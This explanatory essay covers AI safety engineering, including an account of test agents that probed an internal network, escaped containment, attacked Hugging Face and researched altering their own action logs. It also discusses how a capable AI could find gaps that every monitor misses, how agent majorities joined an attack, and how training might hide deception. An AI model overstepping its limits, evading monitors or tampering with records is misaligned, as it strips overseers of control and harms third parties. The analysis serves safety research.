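After the incident, OpenAI tested its safeguards by measuring how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it during ExploitGym. It found that these attempts could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. Even a reduction this large can leave some attempts when many agents are running, and the July tests launched tens of thousands. If one unprotected agent in 100 made an attempt, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about three attempts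 among 30,000 agents.

The company also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, since the agents in a recording can't react to the reviewer. In July, agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and sometimes succeeded. A better test would tell agents that a reviewer is watching and see whether they try to deceive it.

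OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously use AI agents to attack their own defences, because routine changes can open new gaps. Similarly, in Mylius's scenario, a program regularly sends fake attacks to check that the monitors and the human auditor still catch them. Both depend on containment, because a test agent that escapes may do damage its testers can't reverse. Developers therefore need to test the containment before they use it on a capable agent.

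### Stages, rollback and the authority to stop

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a few users, watches for trouble and then gives it to more. If something goes wrong, it can *roll back* to the previous version. This works if trouble appears early, does little damage while the group of users is small, and disappears when the company restores the old version.

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that had no users and that OpenAI didn't intend to release. An AI model's first stage is the developer's own training and testing, and during that stage this one ran with fewer safeguards than a public product. A developer that waits until release to take precautions may therefore be too late.

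Rollback was also harder than restoring servers. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys that the earlier attackers had left behind, and used them to regain control of the shared service. The prototype had been trained while agents could message one another and reach the internet, so it may have learned to look for such opportunities, which restoring clean servers wouldn't undo. OpenAI eventually withdrew the whole family of models, but it found one more version still running six days after staff reported that all of them were shut down.

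The dates on which OpenAI stopped things show how it used its authority:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a test were probing its internal network | Nothing |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared service | That service, with cyber tests resuming on 7 July |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | ExploitGym |
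| 25 July | Much more about what the prototype had done | All training and use of the prototype and models derived from it |

The last stop shows that a leading developer will give up using a valuable model when it considers the danger serious enough. But it came twelve days after the attack ended. The pause in early July came in time but didn't help enough, because OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests before it understood why the agents were looking for weaknesses.

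Carlucci and colleagues found a related gap in developers' published policies. The policies specify who may widen a model's use before its audit is complete, but not who may narrow it. They also mention the power to pause without specifying who holds it. Companies may have assigned these powers internally. If they haven't, an on-call engineer who sees something odd has to guess whether anyone will support a decision to stop.

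A written rule would make that decision easier. For example, any unauthorised internet connection could stop a run automatically, and only a named director could restart it. Such a rule would have applied by 26 May at the latest. It would also cause some unnecessary stops, like the fire commander's unnecessary calls for help. Managers would have to accept these without blaming the engineers, or staff would learn to classify odd events as harmless.

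### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that developers can carry this kind of engineering over to the AI that worries him most. He used to work at a company whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he describes what it took to make such devices work the first time:

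- **A specification.** The engineers knew exactly what the device should do in every situation that mattered.
- **A known environment.** They knew the heat, vibration and radiation it had to survive.
- **A deep model.** They could calculate the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts, and they compared these calculations with detailed measurements from many tests.

Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud computing business, because the business didn't exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things that its owners hadn't thought of. They couldn't specify its actions, predict its surroundings or calculate what it would do.

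He still considers the engineers' standards the bare minimum, because there might be only one chance to get a powerful AGI right, as with the sensor near the Sun. But he complains that nobody knows how to apply them. He suspects that a specification would have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, and says he doesn't know what that would look like.

One reply, which a commenter on Byrnes's essay links to Leveson's methods, is that engineers need to specify only the outcomes they want to prevent. For example, they can require that an agent never deletes customers' data, and they don't have to describe how it should write software. Byrnes answers that a clever AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. An AI that reliably followed the spirit of the rules would need only one rule, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build one. The July attack gives his argument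 some support, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

His answer is strong against rules that the AI itself has to follow, but weaker against limits that something else enforces. An agent without the password to the customer database can't delete the records, whatever its motives, unless it finds another way in. OpenAI's agents did find a way out, through a service they needed for their work. A computer with no network connection would have been harder to escape but also less useful. External limits therefore work best for agents that need very little access, and an AI that runs a company needs a great deal of access.

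Other commenters would start by making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car may succeed 99.99% of the time there and still crash at high speed in cold rain. In his terms, it is reliable but not robust, and only a deep understanding of the car would let engineers predict how it behaves on an untested road.

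The commenters have a good case when it comes to many present uses. A company can specify what an agent that corrects spelling in its manuals should do, test it on thousands of pages and check its work. But ExploitGym was also a fairly narrow task in a controlled environment, and the agents used their general abilities to go beyond the task and get out of the environment. The spelling agent is safe because it can change only the manuals, so a company that later lets it edit production software will have to repeat the analysis.

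Kroll and colleagues would object to this discussion because they think AI isn't so new that established safety methods don't apply. They also decline to discuss hypothetical future systems, so they don't answer Byrnes's question about AGI. The July attack mostly supports their view for the agents companies use now. OpenAI didn't need a deep model of its agents to stop the run on 27 June, because its staff had already traced the activity to the test.

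## Do several AI safeguards fail independently of one another?

AI developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. One program might monitor everything an agent does, for example, while another checks each change before it goes live. Suppose each misses 1% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, the second misses 1% of what gets past the first, so together they miss:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

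Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a kind of action that neither saw in training. The shared cause lets 0.1% of dangerous actions past both monitors. Each also misses 0.9% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide only by chance:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

That is about eleven times as many, and nearly all of these misses are common-cause failures, like the loss of *Challenger*'s two seals. A third monitor with the same weakness would hardly help, because 0.1% of dangerous actions would still get past all three. Halving the rate of common-cause failures would cut the original two monitors' misses to about 0.06%.

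### Twenty-seven programs, many of the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having several people write the same program separately and using the programs' majority answer, a method they called *N-version programming*. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

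Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their results with those of a program they trusted.

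Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, considered only one of the two angles that would show this. Students at both universities made these shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

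Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch unusual mistakes first and leave the ones people share. If that also happens with AI monitors, each monitor could improve while its remaining misses became more like the other monitors' misses. The experiment covered only one small program, though, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if failures were independent, not that it never works.

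Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the one that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

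Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a trio, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. At the 95th percentile, which is less sensitive to such outliers, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program but little against a mistake that many programs shared.

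### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

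Using models from different companies removes only part of this overlap. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure it.

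Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often other models choose the same wrong answer. But for a developer who wants one model to catch another's mistakes, shared errors are a problem whatever their cause.

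Kim and colleagues also had models judge one another. A judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was particularly strong for models from the judge's own developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this more closely with a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. In its simplest form, it compares actual agreement with chance. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, their similarity is:

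(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Nine judge models then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test.

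Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. If this continues, AI supervisors will become less independent of the models they supervise as developers rely on them more. But the study shows a correlation, so it can't establish that similarity causes a judge to favour a model.

### Why comparing pairs isn't enough

A developer with three monitors might check how often each pair fails together. But this doesn't reveal how often all three fail. In both cases below, each monitor misses two attacks and each pair has one miss in common:

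| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor A misses** | Attacks 1 and 2 | Attacks 1 and 2 |
| **Monitor B misses** | Attacks 1 and 3 | Attacks 1 and 3 |
| **Monitor C misses** | Attacks 1 and 4 | Attacks 2 and 3 |
| **All three miss** | Attack 1 | Nothing |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted about 2%. Even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would therefore have been right at most 94.8% of the time. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail a problem.

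Voting can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes a similar problem among 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Five of them belonged to one family, and their shared errors helped outvote the best model when it was right.

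Models' forecasting errors also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human figures come from earlier work, so the comparison is rough.

These experiments involve questions, forecasts and programs, so they don't show how often two monitors miss the same dangerous action by an AI agent. Developers could measure this directly by giving two monitors the same 1,000 staged attacks. Suppose one misses 50 and the other misses 40. If their failures were independent, about two attacks would get past both. If 20 do, the monitors share a weakness, and developers could examine those 20 attacks to find it.

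Showing that joint misses are very rare is much harder. Like a failure test on 1,000 customers, 1,000 attacks without a joint miss can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which is thirty times the 0.01% in the first calculation. Confirming a rate as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 varied attacks without a joint miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that developers need to measure independence again whenever they update a model. It also cites research in which combining models improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. Because combining them still helped, shared errors are no reason to give up a second monitor.

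### Safeguards that break unnoticed

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, calls a flat tyre an *evident failure* because the driver soon notices it. It calls a flat spare a *hidden failure* because the driver may not find out until the spare is needed. At a refinery, a stuck valve can be a hidden failure until a furnace malfunctions and someone has to cut off its fuel.

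A company may go for years without using its procedure for shutting down AI agents, so a fault in it can go unnoticed. Suppose the shutdown system has a 10% chance of breaking each year. If nobody tests it, it has a 41% chance of being broken after five years. If staff test it once a year and repair any fault they find, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the system is broken about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%.

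A hidden failure can also disable several safeguards at once, as when two backup water lines were closed at Three Mile Island. An AI company could make a similar mistake by installing the same faulty update on all its monitors in one day. Staggering the updates would give staff a chance to notice the fault while some monitors still worked.

Tests need to cover the whole procedure. To test a monitor, staff can stage harmless imitations of dangerous actions at unannounced times and count how many alerts reach someone who can act on them. A shutdown test should include the person who would have to make the decision at night, followed by an independent check that every agent has stopped, because staff reports can be wrong, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack. A full shutdown test interrupts useful work, so a company may want to practise on a small group of agents first.

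The essay also warns that training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Suppose a model deceives its developers in a test, and they then train it until it passes. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deception and at passing tests, and the test result would look the same either way. Keeping some tests out of training can help developers distinguish the two cases, but it won't settle the question if the model recognises that it is being tested. The essay supports its warning with reasoning, not an experiment.

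### Blind faults and intelligent opponents

The calculations so far treat dangerous actions as random. Critics of the comparison with ordinary engineering object that a capable AI with harmful aims would look for the case in which every safeguard fails. If two monitors together miss one in 10,000 kinds of action, a random fault will rarely be of that kind, but an AI that knows which kind it is can evade both monitors every time.

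How easily an opponent can find the gap depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. If an agent has to guess, the monitors will catch its first attempt 99.99% of the time. If the company then stops the agent and investigates, the agent has little chance to learn. But if the company lets it continue, 10,000 independent guesses give it a 63% chance of getting through. OpenAI continued its tests after the alert of 27 June, which gave its agents many more attempts.

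Stopping agents helps less if they can work out in advance what the monitor will miss. An agent built on the same model as its monitor may find this easier, because the two are likely to have similar blind spots. The results on shared errors are therefore a reason to use different models for the agent and the monitor, though these may still share some weaknesses.

Supporters of redundancy reply that engineers regularly build reliable systems from unreliable parts. A company may run thousands of AI systems, and if most are trustworthy, they can check one another. Suppose 99.9% are trustworthy, and a randomly chosen committee of five has to approve every dangerous action. If each system's trustworthiness is independent of the others', the chance that most of a committee's members are untrustworthy is about one in 100 million.

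But if all five systems are copies of one model, the 99.9% figure could instead mean that there might be a 0.1% chance that the model itself is untrustworthy, and then the whole committee is too. That is 100,000 times the chance of an untrustworthy majority if the systems' faults were independent. The argument for using many systems works only if their faults are mostly individual. More than half of the OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a majority vote among them might well have approved it.

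Supporters have a better answer when they propose safeguards of different kinds. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, so a simple program can sometimes check the work of a complicated one. For example, a program can block any payment above £1,000 without analysing the agent's reasons for making it. The program shares no training data with the agent, and engineers can test its rule thoroughly. Such rules work best when people can state exactly what they want to prevent.

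Another reply is that an AI with sound aims has no reason to search for gaps in its safeguards, so developers face ordinary faults until something goes wrong with its aims. This is reasonable for many current uses. But developers can't yet verify an AI's aims, so they need some safeguards that would still work if those aims turned out to be bad.

### Letting AI systems vote

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a more formal kind of voting. Several AI modules receive the same input, and one of them proposes an action. The modules exchange messages about the proposal, and the system carries it out only if enough of them agree. If the leader can't get agreement, another module takes its place. The design uses the rule from the Byzantine generals problem, so coping with one faulty module takes four in total.

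This would be useful if an attacker took over one module, because that module couldn't carry out a dangerous action alone or get the others to act on conflicting messages. But the designers have to decide in advance how many faulty modules the system should tolerate, and the guarantee fails if there are more. With four modules, a flaw that affects two of them is enough to break it. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this and recommend using different architectures, training data and suppliers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that different suppliers won't be enough on their own.

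The modules can also agree on a bad decision. deVadoss and Artzt give the example of modules that all undervalue safety in some rare situation. Agreement is also harder to define for language models than for ordinary computers. Two models that are working correctly may answer the same question in different words, so designers would have to reduce their answers to a few options, such as "approve" and "refuse".

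The voting rule matters too. In one of their examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and keeps moving, which could kill someone if the fifth module is right. Letting any one module stop the car would be safer in this case but would cause more false alarms. If each module independently raises a false alarm in 2% of situations, at least one of the five will do so in nearly 10%. That may be too many for a car on a motorway, where sudden braking is dangerous, but acceptable for an AI agent that is about to delete a company's records and can safely wait for a person to check.

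deVadoss and Artzt report no experiment, and running four modules would take roughly four times as much computing as running one. Before paying for this, a company could give four candidate modules the same set of difficult decisions and count how often two or more are wrong at once. Each such case would exceed the single faulty module that the design can tolerate.

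## What would make society resilient to advanced AI?

Monitors, voting and shutdown procedures don't protect people from an AI system when its developer leaves them out, or when someone copies the model and removes them. Hospitals, power companies and ordinary people then have to rely on other defences. *Societal resilience to AI* is a society's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI systems.

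*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for building this capacity. A government or company can change which AI capabilities exist and who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse requests for malware. It can also leave the AI as it is and repair the software that the malware would attack. Bernardi and colleagues call the second approach *adaptation*. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences, and the OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

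### Why restrictions weaken as AI gets cheaper

Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight. A government that can supervise five companies can't supervise everyone who has $10,000, and few people would want it to.

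One company's claim about one model is weak evidence for a general rate, but the ability to train such models did spread. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

A government could restrict only the most advanced models at any given time. Bernardi and colleagues accept that this may stay practical for longer. But an ability that is dangerous in the most advanced models will still be dangerous when cheap models have it, unless society's defences have improved by then.

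Restrictions also fail in simpler ways. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Even a restriction that works can block good uses. For example, keeping virology out of a model so that terrorists can't use it to make a virus also prevents students from using it to understand one.

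*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, compares adapting to advanced AI with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The essay credits speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving, along with seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags. But seatbelts and airbags are changes to cars, and manufacturers had to install them, so the comparison supports making AI itself safer as well as adapting to it.

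### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a small terrorist group uses AI to look for weaknesses in a power company's software. States have already used cyberattacks to cut off power in Ukrainian cities, without AI. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could let much smaller groups do the same, and that these groups would fear retaliation less than a government would.

*Avoidance* means making an attack harder to attempt or less worthwhile for the attacker. For example, governments can agree to pursue cyberterrorists across borders and get better at detecting intruders before they do damage.

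*Defence* means stopping an attempt from causing harm. The power company can use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It can also warn other companies about attacks so that they can prepare.

*Remedy* means limiting the damage after an attack cuts the power. Hospitals need backup power, and engineers need practice at restarting the grid. Compensation doesn't reduce the total damage, but it can keep the loss from ruining the people hit hardest.

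None of these steps has to work perfectly. Suppose groups make ten attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs £50 million. The expected loss is £50 million a year. Then a cheap AI tool triples the number of attempts and doubles the success rate:

30 attempts × 20% × £50 million = £300 million a year

If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage, the loss falls to an eighth of that:

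15 attempts × 10% × £25 million = £37.5 million a year

This is less than the loss before the tool existed, but the calculation assumes that the steps don't undermine one another. If the engineers who restart the grid coordinate over a phone network whose batteries last four hours, a longer power cut will also disrupt the restart.

Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that any particular measure works. They define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, put it in place and measure its effect. A power company might learn that AI can now break into one of its controllers, decide to disconnect it from the internet, and hire testers to check that this worked. If this cycle takes the company three years and attackers get a better tool every year, its defenses will always be out of date.

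### What later proposals would pay for

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast resilience with *non-proliferation*, which means limiting how many people can get powerful AI. They argue that non-proliferation is brittle because a single leak can leave a society with no defence if it relies on keeping a model secret.

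In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose strengthening institutions such as the free press, increasing technical expertise in government, and funding early-warning systems and defences against known risks. They think these measures would help however AI develops. They also favour competition and openly released models, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who takes that danger seriously could accept most of their proposals but reject the open models.

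Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), is more specific. It calls for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and for rewards for people who report flaws in the software used there. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better screening of orders for synthetic biological materials to reduce the risk of biological attacks. They point out that nuclear controls could work because enriched uranium is hard to get, and they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI.

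*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects the earlier essay's claim that AI resembles past technologies but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be right. If AI is more dangerous than the earlier essay suggests, society needs defences even more urgently.

The broadest proposal is Ramzanali and Sitaraman's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026). They want the central goal of AI policy to be resilience across the economy, individuals and communities, and national security. They contrast this with waiting to see what AI does, an approach they think failed with social media.

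Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, concentrates on the accidents that Charles Perrow called normal. He expects AI agents to cause them regularly and wants people at every level to prepare:

- **Individuals** keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach.
- **Companies** limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, in case it orders thousands of parts instead of one.
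- **Power and water companies** keep a way to operate without AI, even if it costs more.
- **Local emergency managers** find out in advance whether they have the authority to disconnect a data centre.

Emergency managers may need new skills as well as new authority. Crews restore power after a storm by clearing trees and repairing lines, but after a power cut caused by AI, they may have to find and stop the responsible system, then remove false data from the power company's computers.

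Jackson argues that these measures would also help a country compete. Suppose AI brings each of two countries £100 billion a year in benefits. The first to adopt it loses £95 billion of this a year to accidents, crime and disruption, leaving £5 billion. The second gets the same AI three years later but loses 5% less, the advantage Jackson uses in his own illustration. It keeps £9.75 billion a year, so its total gains overtake the first country's a little over six years after the first country started.

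This result depends on costs almost cancelling out the benefits. If the leader's costs were only £20 billion, it would gain £80 billion a year and its rival £81 billion, so the rival would take 243 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when AI's costs are low, which is what most supporters of AI expect. His argument about national advantage is therefore weakest in that case, although the precautions could still be worth having.

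*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focuses on *critical infrastructure*, the systems a society can't do without, such as power, water and communications. AI increasingly helps to run these systems and also depends on them. If an AI system that balances the grid fails, the resulting power cut could shut down the data centre that the AI runs on. Engineers would then need to restart the grid without the AI.

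Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and businesses to build in protections now, before AI is so deeply embedded that changes become too expensive. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues for limiting AI's autonomy in infrastructure, because cascading failures can go beyond anything the AI encountered in training. It describes four kinds of oversight and matches them to different sectors according to how complex the task is and how bad a failure would be.

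The proposals overlap, but they would spend money on different things:

| Proposal | What it would fund or require | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues | Risk assessment, incident reporting, gradual release of new models, AI for defenders | Dangerous capabilities will spread |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Security testing for hospitals, schools and grids, and better screening of biological orders | Restrictions are hard to enforce |
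| RAND, March 2026 | Policies that help the economy, communities and national security absorb shocks | AI's effects are hard to predict |
| Jackson | Limits on agents, ways to work without AI, plans for AI accidents | Countries with fewer losses gain more from AI |
| Pendleton and colleagues | Protections in infrastructure while AI is still new there | Later changes will cost too much |

### A word for almost anything

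One could object that a programme covering newspapers, power stations and DNA orders uses "resilience" to mean any policy its supporters like. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that even "societal resilience" is a disputed term, which people sometimes use interchangeably with "community resilience".

Writers don't always agree on what needs protecting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry itself more resilient, so that rival countries have less reason to attack it. A well-protected data centre would serve that purpose, but it wouldn't help a hospital recover from an attack by someone using AI.

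Supporters can reply that "health" is just as broad, yet doctors still treat particular diseases. A proposal becomes testable when it specifies what has to keep working, through what disturbance, and who is responsible. Unlike "Strengthen communities", "Every hospital can run its ventilators for 72 hours without mains power or the internet" meets that standard if someone checks it each year.

But a government that paid only for measures it could test would mostly buy robustness, because a test needs a specified disturbance. Spare staff help with events nobody has specified, so they would again be the easiest item to cut.

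### When everyone depends on the same few providers

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to schedule operations, and each AI provider fails on one day in 100. If every hospital has its own provider and the failures are independent, about one hospital has a problem on an average day, and its neighbours can take its urgent patients. The chance that ten or more hospitals have a problem on the same day is less than one in ten million.

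Suppose 100 hospitals all use the same provider, which fails one day in 100. On that day, every hospital has a problem and none has a neighbour that can help. The average number of failures is the same as if each hospital had its own equally reliable provider, but sharing one removes the help from neighbours that David Woods considers essential.

One large provider may be more reliable than 100 small ones. If each small provider fails one day in 100 and the large one fails one day in 1,000, customers experience 90% fewer failures on average. The large provider can also repair a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas 100 separate systems might need 100 updates. But a failure would still affect all of its customers at once.

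Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 about the concentration of essential systems in a handful of cloud companies. They think several large outages since then have confirmed the danger, including the AWS outage of October 2025, which spread from a single database. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in shared AI models, because an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can use it against every product built on that model. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

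Market shares give only a rough idea of how much society depends on a particular AI or cloud provider. A hospital might buy scheduling software from one company and a records system from another, without knowing that both use the same AI model or the same cloud. A more useful figure would be the number of hospitals that would have to cancel operations if a particular provider failed. To get it, a government would have to ask hospitals and their suppliers what they rely on.

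Kolasky called for this kind of mapping in an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, along with tests of whether one failure spreads to other systems. He has a commercial interest in the subject, as a senior vice-president at Exiger, which sells risk-management services, but the suggestion is sensible. A hospital could begin by switching off its AI scheduler for an hour on a quiet day and checking what else stops working.

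Buying from a second provider helps only if the two are independent. A copy of the same model on another cloud would survive a cloud outage but would have the same weaknesses. The research on correlated errors suggests that even a different model might share some of them.

A data centre may run AI for many customers. If one customer's agent starts disrupting a power grid, the data centre's operator may find it hard to identify that agent. Shutting down the whole data centre would stop the agent, but might also stop a hospital's records system. Jackson therefore wants operators to be able to find and isolate a single AI system.

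SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation for the US government to designate AI companies, data centres and specialised hardware as critical infrastructure. This would give them access to federal resources, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA would lead their protection. But the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, so agreeing on a lead agency could be difficult.

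### What governments and donors have done

The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widely available. Bernardi and colleagues cite this as an example of adapting before harm occurs.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They cite a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks. The letter had led to no action as of their 2026 essay. They suspect that resilience suffers because it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide funding, while a president can restrict a few companies with a single order.

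AI companies have their own programmes, including OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software. Narayanan and Kapoor think these are important but not enough. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a much larger commitment of $25 billion from its non-profit foundation to health and AI resilience. Part of that money is for curing diseases rather than resilience, and money that has been committed has not necessarily reached a hospital or a power company.

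Other efforts are at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* is recruiting working groups and asking for donations to protect services that keep people alive, such as water and health care. The institute wants the operators of these services to work with AI and security specialists, since the best solution may not involve software. For example, a valve that someone can close by hand still works after an attacker takes over the computers.

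The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) makes 18 recommendations to the US government, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. The coalition reports that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers. It represents an industry that would benefit from more security spending, so independent figures on these attacks would strengthen its case.

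Inputs such as grants, meetings and recommendations don't show whether a city would now recover faster from an attack. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes measuring the capacities that should make a society resilient. Such scores could reveal obvious gaps, but like the resilience scores for hospitals, they would still need to be checked against real disruptions.

A randomised trial would provide better evidence of whether a measure improves resilience. For example, a government could give AI-assisted security testing to 30 of 60 small water companies, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Before the other 30 receive it, hired testers could attack copies of all 60 companies' systems and time the recovery. If the first 30 recover no faster, the government should spend the money on something else.

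### Can defenders keep up?

An attacker can use a new AI model on the day it becomes available, but a hospital has to find the money, approve the software, train its staff and repair old equipment that it can't easily switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays like these to make AI spread slowly through the economy, but they accept that attackers don't face them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders have coped with this before. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than people at finding some software flaws. Defenders benefited more from them, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. This is more encouraging for large software companies than for a small hospital, which may have no one who can use the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor name hospitals, schools and power grids among the places at real risk.

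They also admit that earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms first appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Society adapted to worms after several years of damage, but a similar delay could do much more harm if the next attack is on a water supply.

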